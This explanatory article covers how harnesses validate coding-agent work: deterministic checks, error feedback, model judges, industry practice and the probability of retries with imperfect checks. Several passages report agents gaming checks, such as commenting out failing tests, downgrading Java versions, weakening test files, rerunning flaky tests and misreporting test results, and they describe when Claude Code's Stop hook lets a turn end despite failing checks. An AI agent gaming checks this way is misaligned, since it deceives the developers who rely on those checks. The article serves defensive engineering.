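# Validating the work of language-model agents: deterministic checks, error feedback and second-agent review

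## How an agent's work is checked before it is accepted

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again. The model produces only text, so an ordinary program called the harness runs the tools, passes their output back to the model and continues the loop until something ends it. Agents edit source code, query databases and make bookings. They also make mistakes, and because each action builds on the results of earlier ones, an uncaught mistake can carry into later work. Harnesses therefore contain validators, which inspect an agent's step or finished result and return a verdict. A validator can be a compiler, a test suite or a second language model instructed to look for faults.

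### Steps, turns and the claim to have finished

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines the smaller units of an agent's work. A tool call is the model's request that the harness run a tool, such as a shell command. A step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow. A turn runs from the message that starts the work until the harness returns control. Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is "a request, not a decision". The harness makes the decisions, which according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) include when to run validation, how to recover from failures and when execution may stop.

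*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, responds either with a tool call or with a message for the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", ends the turn and signals that the work is complete, but nothing in this basic loop checks the message against the files on disk.

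*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of this gap. A booking agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a query can check. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes the design rule that a harness should detect any divergence between the agent's claim and the real state, and verify that state with ordinary code. A reply can also be unreliable simply because a dropped connection cut it off. Joshi's own harness stored one such reply, which had arrived without any finish reason, as a complete answer.

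### What programs can check

Suppose a web shop charges €4.90 for shipping on every order, and a developer asks an agent to make shipping free for orders of €50 or more. The shop's code is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and stores all amounts in cents. Before anyone relies on the agent's change, several programs can run deterministic checks on it, which are meant to give the same result every time for the same input.

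The checks that need the least computation test the form of a tool call. The call reaches the harness as structured text, and a schema lists the fields it must contain and their types. The shell tool in Codex, for instance, requires a `command` field containing a list of strings. A call without this field fails within milliseconds, before any command runs, but a well-formed call passes even if its command would delete the wrong folder.

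A parser checks whether the agent's files follow the grammar of their programming language, much as a schema checks the structure of its tool calls. This catches errors such as a missing bracket or a file that stops halfway. Code that parses can still call functions that do not exist.

Linters search source code for patterns that developers regard as errors or bad style, such as an unused variable or a function 400 lines long. Teams can also add their own rules. In the application behind *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), one rule prevents code that calls outside services from importing anything from the layer above it. The error message restates the whole layering scheme to give the agent the information it needs to fix the violation. Rules like this can enforce only requirements that can be expressed in terms of imports, file names and folder structure, so they would not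 catch a change that mistakenly waived shipping on small orders and charged it on large ones.

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression yields (a number, a string, a customer record) and rejects any use that does not fit. In many languages the compiler does this as it builds the program. The main advantage of type checking over testing is that it covers code no test ever executes. How much it can catch depends on the language, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) lists strong typing among the properties that make a codebase easier to control in this way. Type checking does not catch a wrong value of the right type, such as an amount of 940 that should be 490.

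Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with expected values, so they are the first check that shows what the software actually does. A suite can take anywhere from seconds to hours to run, depending on its size. The project's existing tests protect behaviour that developers previously chose to test, and they catch an agent that breaks the checkout page while changing the shipping fee. They don't cover the free shipping rule, because it did not exist when the developers wrote them.

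Somebody has to write new tests for the new behaviour. Anthropic's training material for engineers recommends a fixed order for bug fixes: write a test that reproduces the bug, run it, confirm that it fails for the expected reason, commit it, and only then ask the agent for a fix, with edits to the test file blocked. If the test already passes on the faulty code, it can't show whether a later change fixed the bug. Anthropic calls a test written this way proof that the bug is gone, which is a little strong, since the test covers only the inputs somebody put in it. Tests are also weaker when the agent writes them itself. Their results are still deterministic, but a model chose the inputs and expected values, and a single misreading of the request can produce both wrong code and a test that agrees with it. Mutation testing is a partial remedy. A tool deliberately adds small faults to the code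 and counts how many of them make a test fail.

Some projects can use a stronger check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that write security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. A program called GNATprove then tries to prove that the code meets its specification. A completed proof holds for all inputs. When a proof fails, the tool returns a precise error message, often with a counterexample. The project also checks its code's output against published test answers, which are exact to the byte but cover only the listed inputs.

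Even a proof shows only that the code matches its written specification. If the specification mistakenly sets the shop's threshold at €500, the prover will confirm code that uses the wrong threshold. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* argues that no check of any kind can establish correctness if the person never clearly specified what they wanted. Checks that are meant to be deterministic can also give varying results. For example, a test that reads the clock or calls a server over the network may pass at noon and fail at midnight on identical code.

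### Model judges and second agents

A harness can use a model judge for questions that no existing general program can answer, such as whether an edit stays within the request or whether an error message will make sense to a customer. The judge is a language model that receives the request, the work and usually some written criteria, and returns a verdict with reasons. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares model judges with graders written as code. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that does not match the expected pattern. Model judges can handle open-ended tasks and free-form output, but their verdicts vary between runs, they cost more, and they need calibration against human experts before their accuracy can be trusted.

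The simplest judge is a single call to a model. A second agent runs separately with its own context and sometimes its own tools, so it can open neighbouring files or execute the code before it answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both through hooks, which are checks or other actions that the harness triggers at fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's hooks reference page, a prompt hook sends a model a single prompt and reads back a decision, while an agent hook starts a helper agent that can read and search files before deciding.

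The reviewing agent runs separately from the agent that did the work. Both may use the same underlying model, but they receive different input. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code explains that a reviewer that starts with a fresh context works from the criteria and the diff (the list of changed lines), without the reasoning that led to the change. A harness uses fallback verification when it runs a second agent only for questions that no available deterministic check can settle.

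### The loop and its exits

Put together, the parts make a short program:

```
feedback = none
repeat at most N times:
    work = agent(task, feedback)            # propose
    failure = none
    for check in checks:                    # programs first, then the judge
        verdict, message = check(task, work)
        if verdict is not "pass":
            failure = message
            break                           # stop at the first failure
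    if failure is none:
        return ACCEPTED, work
    feedback = failure                      # error feedback
if a person is available:
    return HANDED OVER, work, feedback
return FAILED, feedback
```

Error feedback is the information from a failed check that the harness puts into the model's next prompt. A repair round is one cycle of failed check, feedback and corrected attempt. The harness can instead make a fresh attempt, discarding the failed work and its error message and starting again from the original prompt. The limit N is needed because some failures never resolve, for instance when a test contradicts the request. Running the cheap programs before the judge usually saves money, though the best order depends on the checks. The agents in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) used error feedback while changing code across thousands of software components.

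The condition in the listing reads "is not pass", so work is not accepted when a check crashes or times out without returning a verdict. A condition that reads "is fail" would accept that work.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists four points where a harness can place checks: the initial instructions, reminders in the middle of a turn, gates at completion, and independent review. The first two leave the agent to decide whether to run a check. An agent instructed to "run the tests before reporting a task complete" may run them, forget, or run them and misreport the results. An acceptance gate stops the work from proceeding until the gate's validators approve it, and the harness enforces this whatever the model writes.

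In Claude Code, developers can use a Stop hook to run a script of their choice when the agent tries to end its turn. If the script exits with code 2, the turn continues and the model receives the script's error text as the explanation. The reference page documents two cases in which a turn can end without passing the check. After a hook has blocked the agent eight consecutive times, Claude Code lets the turn end at the next block even if the check still fails. The count resets whenever the model calls a tool, and developers can raise the cap. If a hook relies on an external tool server that is not connected, the harness logs an error and continues without the check. Joshi proposes recording exactly one end reason for every turn, because otherwise a turn that finished looks the same as one that failed partway.

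Many teams therefore run another check outside the agent's session. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, the programs that ran during the session run again on a clean machine after the agent's change is merged into the shared code. Checks also need protection from the agent, because an agent that can edit the test files can get past a failing test by weakening it. To prevent this, Anthropic's training material recommends a hook that blocks such edits during a fix.

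### One change, four attempts

The web shop's function `shippingCents` takes an order total in cents and currently always returns a fee of 490 cents. The developer has written two new tests, which require the fee to stay at 490 cents for an order of 4,999 cents and drop to 0 for an order of 5,000 cents. The harness allows five attempts.

The agent's first version of the central line is `return totalCents >= 5000 ? "free" : 490`. It parses and passes the linter, but the compiler rejects it because the function is declared to return a number and the line can return the string "free". The harness stops before running any tests and sends back the message "Type 'string' is not assignable to type 'number'", with the file name and line number.

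For its second attempt, the agent writes `return totalCents > 5000 ? 0 : 490`. The types are now correct and the program compiles, but one of the new tests fails because the function returns 490 for 5,000 cents instead of 0. The agent has read "€50 or more" as "more than €50". No type checker could find this mistake, since the types are the same whether the comparison uses `>` or `>=`.

The third attempt uses `>=`, and every test passes. But the agent has also rewritten `refundCents`, another function in the same file, so that refunds no longer include the shipping fee. The new version compiles, and the project has no tests for refunds. The harness gives the request and the diff to a model judge, which returns a failing verdict with the reason that the request does not mention refunds. The agent restores the old function. The harness runs all the checks again on this fourth attempt, because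 a repair can break something that worked before, and then accepts it.

Only the judge caught the refund edit, because the project had no other check that could detect it. A developer could have written a refund test. If the function had been in another file, a ten-line script comparing the changed files with a permitted list would also have caught the edit.

A false acceptance occurs when a validator passes work that is wrong. If the developer had tested only orders of €40 and €60, the second attempt would have passed the tests, and a customer with a basket of exactly €50 would have paid €4.90 too much unless the judge caught the error. The term can apply to a single check or to the gate as a whole. The compiler passed the faulty second attempt, but the gate did not, because a later test rejected it.

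A false rejection occurs when a validator fails correct work. Suppose an old test still requires a €60 order to pay the fee of 490. The correct change will fail that test, and an agent that follows the error message will put the fee back. Judges make this error too. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. In the shop example, such a reviewer might object that the figure 5,000 belongs in a configuration file. If the harness treats that remark as a failure, it sends correct code back for another repair round, in which the agent may break it.

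## What teams that run coding agents report

Spotify, Anthropic, Stripe and Wix have described how they check the work of coding agents they use internally. At Spotify, Anthropic and Stripe, an agent usually delivers its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other people can inspect before anyone merges them into the shared code. A continuous integration (CI) system builds and tests the changes on separate machines.

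### Three ways a change can fail

For years, Spotify's engineers used scripts to make the same change, such as a library upgrade, across thousands of separate software components. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by two Spotify engineers, reports that the scripts cut the time for a migration from nearly a year to under a week for 70% of the components. The other 30% contained too many special cases, so Spotify built Honk, a background coding agent that works from a written prompt with nobody watching. Honk had produced more than 1,500 pull requests by the time Spotify published *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), the first post in a series about the agent.

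Spotify worries about three kinds of failure. The first is that the agent produces no pull request, which is a minor annoyance because an engineer can make the change by hand. The second is a pull request that fails in CI, which leaves an engineer to decide whether to repair half-broken code. The third and most serious is a pull request that passes CI but does the wrong thing. Reviewers can easily miss such a fault among changes to thousands of components, and merging it can break the live service. Spotify blames sparse tests, agents that make unrequested changes, and agents that can't work out how to run a component's build.

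Spotify's harness handles the build for the agent. The agent has a single verification tool, and when the agent calls it, the harness selects which validators (Spotify calls them verifiers) to run. For instance, if a component's root folder contains a `pom.xml` file, the harness turns on the verifier for Maven, a Java build tool. The harness does not show the agent which programs will run.

The verifiers also shorten what those programs print. A failed build can produce hundreds of lines, mostly unrelated to the fault, that would take up room in the model's prompt. Many of the verifiers use regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to pick out the most relevant error messages, and they return a very short message when a check succeeds. Spotify found the filtering code tedious to write but very useful, though it gives no figures for the effect.

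The agent can call the tool at any time. Whether or not it does, the harness uses Claude Code's Stop hook to run every relevant verifier before opening a pull request. If a verifier fails, the harness doesn't open the pull request, and the user sees an error message. Engineers waste less time on a missing pull request than on a half-broken one, though the gate doesn't make the agent more capable.

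At first, the verifiers ran only on Linux machines with x86 processors, so they could not build Spotify's iOS apps, which need macOS. By March 2026, InfoQ reports, Spotify had moved the checks out of the agent's environment. Honk now pushes its changes to a separate branch on GitHub, a verification service starts the CI builds, and the pull request opens only after full validation. Pull requests should therefore rarely fail in CI, but a change can still pass and be wrong.

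### The judge that Spotify removed

Builds and tests did not catch agents that did more than the prompt asked, such as refactoring code or disabling an unreliable test. Some of these extra changes help the agent's work pass these checks. The Spotify engineers at QCon described agents that commented out failing tests or downgraded the Java version to make a build pass.

Spotify therefore added a model judge, which received the original prompt and the diff and ran after all the other verifiers. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone outside its instructions. The agent was able to correct course after about half of these vetoes.

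Spotify had not evaluated the judge when it published these numbers, so nobody could say how many of the 250 vetoes were right. The correction rate doesn't show this either, because removing a useful edit to satisfy the judge also counts as a correction, even though the result may be worse than the version the judge rejected. To tell good vetoes from bad ones, engineers would have had to review a sample of vetoed and approved changes themselves.

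In the QCon talk a few months later, the team said that the judge had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes, so at least some of the vetoes were false rejections. As the models improved, Spotify removed the judge and relied on verification steps written into the prompt, which it found sufficient. InfoQ gives no error rate from before or after the removal. The decision makes sense if agents had started to stay within their instructions more often, because the judge would then have fewer bad changes to catch but could still reject good ones as often as before. Spotify kept the builds and tests as an acceptance gate, but it now relies on the prompt to keep the agent within its task.

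### Tests that use the whole application

Claude writes about 90% of the code in Claude Code, and the product's team puts much of its effort into better tests. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends end-to-end tests above all others. These tests operate the whole application as a user would, for example by putting an item in a cart, checking out and looking for the confirmation page. A unit test typically runs only one function, so a feature can fail even when every function in it passes its unit tests.

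A failed end-to-end test can also produce better error feedback. Osmani contrasts the message "Timeout after 30s" with a report containing a screenshot, a list of completed steps, and an explanation that the "Place order" button stayed disabled because the payment form never loaded. An agent can act on the report immediately.

Osmani (2026) acknowledges in *Agentic Verification* that end-to-end tests are slower and less reliable than unit tests. He also warns that an agent faced with unreliable tests learns to rerun them instead of fixing the code. End-to-end tests, the kind he values most, are therefore also the most likely to cause this problem, so he recommends keeping a small set that covers only the important user journeys.

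End-to-end tests, which Osmani calls difficult to fool, still depend on the cases somebody chose. In the shipping example, tests with baskets of €40 and €60 would miss the error at exactly €50. Property tests reduce this dependence. The developer or agent writes a rule that should always hold, and a library generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks it. Common rules are that decoding an encoded value returns the original, that an account balance never becomes negative, or that running a migration twice has the same effect as running it once. For the web shop, the rule could be that shipping is free for any total of 5,000 cents or more. A generator that tries the lowest total in that range would find the error. As with any test, an agent that has misread the task can repeat the mistake in the rule it writes.

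Differential tests run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the results, so they don't need a written rule about the right answer. The inputs can be random or come from real traffic. The team has to filter out differences that don't matter, such as spacing, and keeps a list of the changes it intended. These tests suit migrations, where behaviour should stay the same. They would also have caught the unrequested edit to `refundCents` in the web shop.

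Besides running tests, Claude can start the changed application, operate it and inspect the result, using stored instructions and tools such as a browser's debugging interface. A feature map lists what users can do, how they reach each feature and what should happen, which the agent can use as a grading guide. When an agent repeatedly fails the same check, such as one that looks for user data in logs, developers can add a hook or write a more explicit rule in the project's instruction file. Osmani says this mostly stops the problem from returning.

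He also reports that in Anthropic's internal testing, a separate grader agent that checked Claude's work against a written rubric raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Of the companies' accounts, this comes closest to an experiment, because it compares work with and without the grader. But 10 points was the best result, not the average, and the tasks involved generating structured files, not changing the Claude Code codebase. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grader's criticism and how much from giving Claude another attempt.

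### Error messages that contain the repair

Wix, which makes a website builder, adds repair instructions to its validators' error messages, whereas Spotify shortens error messages. Wix's *How to Build AI Agents That Fix Themselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has set a link's font size to 32 pixels, which the site's design rules don't allow. The validator names the file and the element, reports that "32px" is not a permitted size, and points to the design file and a usage guide. A validator can combine the two approaches by removing irrelevant output and then attaching the one page of documentation that applies.

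Wix uses the same method to keep tool descriptions out of the prompt. An online shop may offer an agent dozens of tools, such as those for choosing product variants or filtering products, and their full schemas would take up a lot of space. Wix registers the tools without describing their parameters. When the agent first calls a tool without knowing its parameters, the validator blocks the call and returns the tool's complete schema, and the agent calls it correctly on the second try. This saves the most space when the agent needs few of the available tools, because the first call to each new tool can fail and add its schema to the context.

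Web services could do this too. Kfir Bloch, an engineer at Wix, proposes that a service receiving an invalid request should reply with the expected fields, the permitted values and a link to instructions. If an order lacks a size, for example, the reply would list S, M and L as the valid sizes.

Wix says raw compiler output often leads agents to try a bad fix, get a different error, undo the fix and start again. It offers no measurements, and experiments on the content of error messages are a better guide. Wix also claims that its loop runs in milliseconds for fractions of a cent. That is plausible for the validators, but each repair round also calls the model, which takes longer and costs more. The loop runs until the work passes, with no stated limit, so an agent that can't satisfy a validator could become expensive.

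Wix uses a model judge only for goals that programs can't test, such as whether a layout will encourage more purchases, and only after the validators have passed the work. Wix does this because a judge focused on the goal may approve a page that looks right but has security or accessibility faults. A judge may also miss bugs, report ones that don't exist, or approve bad work to end the loop.

### When a person takes over

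The payments company Stripe runs coding agents, called minions, that produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code, according to Stripe's *Minions*. Stripe sets a firm limit on repairs and uses a program called a blueprint to set the order of the work. Some steps in the blueprint, such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", start an agent. Others, such as "Run configured linters" and "Push changes", run ordinary code without a model, so the linters run every time.

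At Stripe, a local program selects and runs linters in under five seconds, and the minion fixes what they find before its changes go to CI. CI then selects the relevant tests from more than three million. Many of the tests have automatic fixes, which the system applies without calling the model. If other failures remain, the minion gets one more chance to fix them. After the second CI run, the branch goes back to the engineer who started the task.

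Stripe limits the agent to two rounds because each CI run uses tokens, computing and time, and because it believes further rounds bring diminishing returns. It does not report how many failures the second round repairs or how many a third would have repaired, so the limit reflects its judgement of whether another round is worth the resources. Experiments on repair rounds give more direct evidence on that question. When a branch still fails, an engineer can take it over, and Stripe finds that a partly correct change is often an excellent starting point. People also review every change that passes.

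Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team bases human approval requirements on the risk of a change. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, build and linter, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, CI runs, several agents search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether to keep each finding, which should reduce false rejections. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, but changes to some parts of the code always need at least one.

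Approved changes enter a queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the shared code, because two changes that each work alone can fail together. Anthropic's employees then use the new version before the public does, and the team can switch off a feature or undo a change if something goes wrong. With these protections, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without an increase in reverts (undone changes) or incidents.

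Automated review can run for many rounds before a person steps in. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights a pull request from the team's account that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, and a reviewer that focused mostly on code that predated the change. A reviewer that comments on old code can keep finding faults however good the change is, so a harness needs a limit on review rounds as well as on test failures.

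The developer paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every automated reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, which also wrote most of the code. In his own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already approved and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is good reason to suspect that one model's approval is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the second reviewer must be a different model, because another run of Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Experiments on model judges can separate the effect of a second review from the effect of using a different model.

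At Spotify, human review has become the bottleneck. Honk, the company's coding agent, once took three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests, but by March 2026 it took ten days. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the frequency of pull requests rose by 76% across the company. In response, Spotify lets engineers who run a migration approve their own pull requests, and it is considering merging documentation changes automatically. It is also making its components more alike, because its agents perform measurably worse in codebases that mix many technologies and patterns. Linters alert the agent when it uses a pattern that Spotify advises against.

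### What the companies' figures leave open

The Claude Code team reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that had to be reverted fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts could still have risen slightly. If 50 of 1,000 merged pull requests had needed reverting in June, doubling the total and lowering the rate by 40% would have meant 60 reverts among 2,000 in September.

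The team also didn't run a comparison group of changes through the old process, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewers, the tests, better models or smaller pull requests. Spotify says that without feedback loops its agents often produce code that doesn't work. This is believable because its engineers watched it happen, but it likewise doesn't show how much any single verifier contributed.

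The companies also choose what to count. A count of reverts leaves out faults that nobody notices, and it may leave out bugs that the team fixes with a new change. Stripe reports how many pull requests were merged but not how many runs its engineers started, so the success rate is unknown. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its automated reviewer. The reviewer may be catching more bugs, but false alarms would also raise the share.

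Some of the companies sell what they describe. Anthropic sells Claude Code and its automated reviewer, and Spotify offers Honk to other companies as part of its Portal for Backstage product. Stripe uses its minions internally, though both of its posts about them end by advertising engineering jobs. Companies also have less reason to write about agents they abandoned. Spotify's admission that its judge blocked valid changes therefore deserves more weight than a general claim of success, even though Spotify gives no error rate.

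## The mathematics of checking each step with imperfect checks

The companies report few error rates for their checks, so their accounts can't show how much checking a long task needs. Probability theory can show how such rates combine, but the results depend on assumptions about how errors arise.

### How small error rates add up

If a task has m steps that must all be right, and an agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability q^m. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 90.4% of 10-step tasks, 36.6% of 100-step tasks and only 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. Raising the accuracy per step to 99.9% raises the 100-step figure to 90.5%, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long with about the same success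 rate.

Under the formula, any single error makes the whole task fail. That is too strict for an agent that mistypes a file name, reads the error message and tries again. So q has to mean the chance that a step is right by the time the agent moves on, and a check can raise that chance.

### What a check does to the odds

Now let the harness check every step and make a fresh attempt whenever the check rejects one. The check has a false acceptance rate a, the share of wrong attempts that it passes, and a false rejection rate r, the share of right attempts that it fails. Each attempt ends in one of four ways:

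- right and accepted, with probability q(1 − r)
- right and rejected, with probability qr
- wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − q)a
- wrong and rejected, with probability (1 − q)(1 − a)

A rejection leads to another attempt with the same four probabilities, so only the two kinds of acceptance can end the process. The accuracy of accepted work is the share of acceptances that are right:

```
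accuracy of accepted work = q(1 − r) / ( q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a )
```

The table shows results for agents of different quality, using a check that passes one in ten wrong attempts and never rejects a right one (a = 0.1, r = 0).

| Accuracy of one attempt (q) | Accuracy of an accepted step | 100 steps, unchecked | 100 steps, each checked | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 1.0 |
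| 99% | 99.9% | 36.6% | 90.4% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 0.003% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 90.9% | almost 0 | 0.007% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 52.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5.3 |

In the last row, accepted work is right only 53% of the time, however many retries the harness allows, because the formula doesn't include the number of retries. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the check will accept something.

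Passing the check multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − r)/a, which here is 10. Odds of 99 to 1 become 990 to 1, while odds of 1 to 9 become only 10 to 9. If a check accepts right and wrong work equally often, the multiplier is 1, and the retries cost money without improving the odds.

False rejections do less damage to accuracy. With r = 0.2, the multiplier falls from 10 to 8, and the 99% agent completes 88% of its 100-step tasks instead of 90%. But they matter a great deal when the harness limits the number of attempts per step. With a limit of two, the harness rejects both attempts on about 4% of steps, and only about 1% of 100-step tasks get through without a halt. With a limit of five, 96% do.

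These figures assume that the check rejects correct attempts at random, which a deterministic check doesn't do. In the web shop, the old test that expects a shipping charge on a €60 order rejects every correct version of the change. So r is 1 for that step, and the harness can accept only wrong work or nothing at all.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success when the harness can make at most N attempts. It is the accuracy of accepted work multiplied by the chance that the check accepts at least one attempt:

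```
success = accuracy of accepted work × ( 1 − (1 − s)^N )
where s = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a, the chance that one attempt is accepted
```

For the 10% agent with five attempts, this gives 34% right results, 31% wrong ones and 35% with nothing accepted. Raising the limit to 20 attempts gives 52% right and 47% wrong. The extra attempts mostly replace visible failures with accepted work, nearly half of which is wrong.

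With a single attempt, the formula reduces to q(1 − r), which cannot exceed q. A check without a retry can therefore stop wrong work from going out, but it cannot produce more correct work. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent attempted 492 real software issues, and a model judge scored each proposed fix. When the agent had one attempt, accepting only fixes that scored above 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes.

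### Why more retries can do harm

Much of the enthusiasm for retries came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, an open model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. It looked as if a cheap model with enough attempts could beat an expensive one.

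That result depends on being able to recognise a correct attempt. The tests used to select fixes also defined success, so the false acceptance rate was zero by construction. On a set of mathematics problems without an automatic checker, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues instead chose the answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the largest gain in correct answers over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Both methods often failed to select a correct answer when one was among the attempts.

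In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of simple Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests to accept or reject code, and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether the accepted code was right. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often than stronger models'. For many of the weaker models, accepted code was right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, and unlimited retries could not close that gap. These models are now old, but the limit on accuracy follows from the formula and applies to any model whose check sometimes passes wrong work. A proof checker can avoid this limit because its false acceptance rate is practically zero, provided that the specification is right.

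Iyengar measured a different rate on the same benchmarks and found the opposite trend. Tests passed only 1.5% of the wrong solutions from one of the weakest models but 31% of GPT-4o's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Both findings can be true. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong attempts pass, 83% of its accepted work is right. A strong model that is right 90% of the time reaches 97%, even if 30% of its wrong attempts pass, because it makes far fewer of them.

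More attempts can do harm, rather than merely stop helping, when a false acceptance has consequences, such as time spent tracing a bug in a live service. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct solution, zero when no attempt passed, and a penalty for wrong code that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, because attempting the task scored worse than leaving it alone.

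This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, and a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The model itself doesn't get worse by trying again. Stroebl and colleagues describe this by dividing tasks into two kinds, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval. About 58% of tasks are easy, and the model gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests pass every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The next table applies these numbers to tasks on which every earlier attempt has failed the tests.

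| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of accepting right code | Chance of accepting wrong code | Highest penalty at which the attempt is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 points |
| 2nd | 83% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 points |
| 3rd | 97% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 points |

By the third attempt, the harness is more likely to accept wrong code than right code. If the penalty for a false acceptance is two points, the harness should stop after the first attempt. This supports Stripe's limit of two CI runs for a reason besides the cost of computing, since a branch that has failed twice is more likely than average to be one the agent can't fix. But for some of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested, the share of false acceptances rose only slowly with further attempts, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. They found no reason for the difference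 between models. Their experiments used only fresh attempts, so the numbers don't apply directly to repair rounds, in which an error message may change q.

### How to divide a fixed budget

A team with a fixed budget can use it for more attempts, a stronger model or more checking. Iyengar compared common rules for making this choice on public data from mathematics, science questions, programming and software agents, and each rule did badly in some cases. Always using the strongest model scored about 12 percentage points below the best choice in hindsight on mathematics problems. When the budget was too small for even one attempt by that model, the rule produced no answer, while three attempts by a smaller model would have solved 36% of the problems.

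Repeated attempts at the same problem also help less than a simple calculation suggests. Llama 3 8B solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helped less than expected because both models tended to fail on the same problems. For one pair, mixing the models would have gained 5 points if their errors were independent, but it gained only 1.6.

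Model judges also share blind spots, which limits what a harness gains by asking several of them about the same answer and following the majority. A majority vote raises the odds multiplier, and so the accuracy of accepted work, only if it raises the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. Iyengar tested this with a pool of eight judges, drawing one at random for each call. On one mathematics benchmark, going from one call to nine increased the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it increased the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor, from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter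 and raised final success by up to 4.8 points.

Iyengar's own method, SPLIT, runs a small pilot on tasks with known answers to estimate how often the models are right, how often the checks err and how much the errors overlap. It then uses the success formula to choose the division. On new tasks, the best version of SPLIT in each setting came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. SPLIT did not always clearly beat simple rules, however. With real programming tests, it was not significantly better than always using the strongest model. Several of the comparisons also used a simulated check. The pilot is probably the most useful part for a team, but it has to be repeated when the model changes, because a new model makes different mistakes.

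### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested how far step-by-step checking can go. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets 99.9% of its moves right would make about a thousand errors.

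MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results, which the harness puts into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so it doesn't grow as the task goes on.

The harness uses votes instead of a program that knows the right move. It samples several replies to the same prompt and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree on the same answer, which is the worst case. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that puts the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, so the odds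 that the accepted answer is right are the odds that a single vote is right, raised to the power k.

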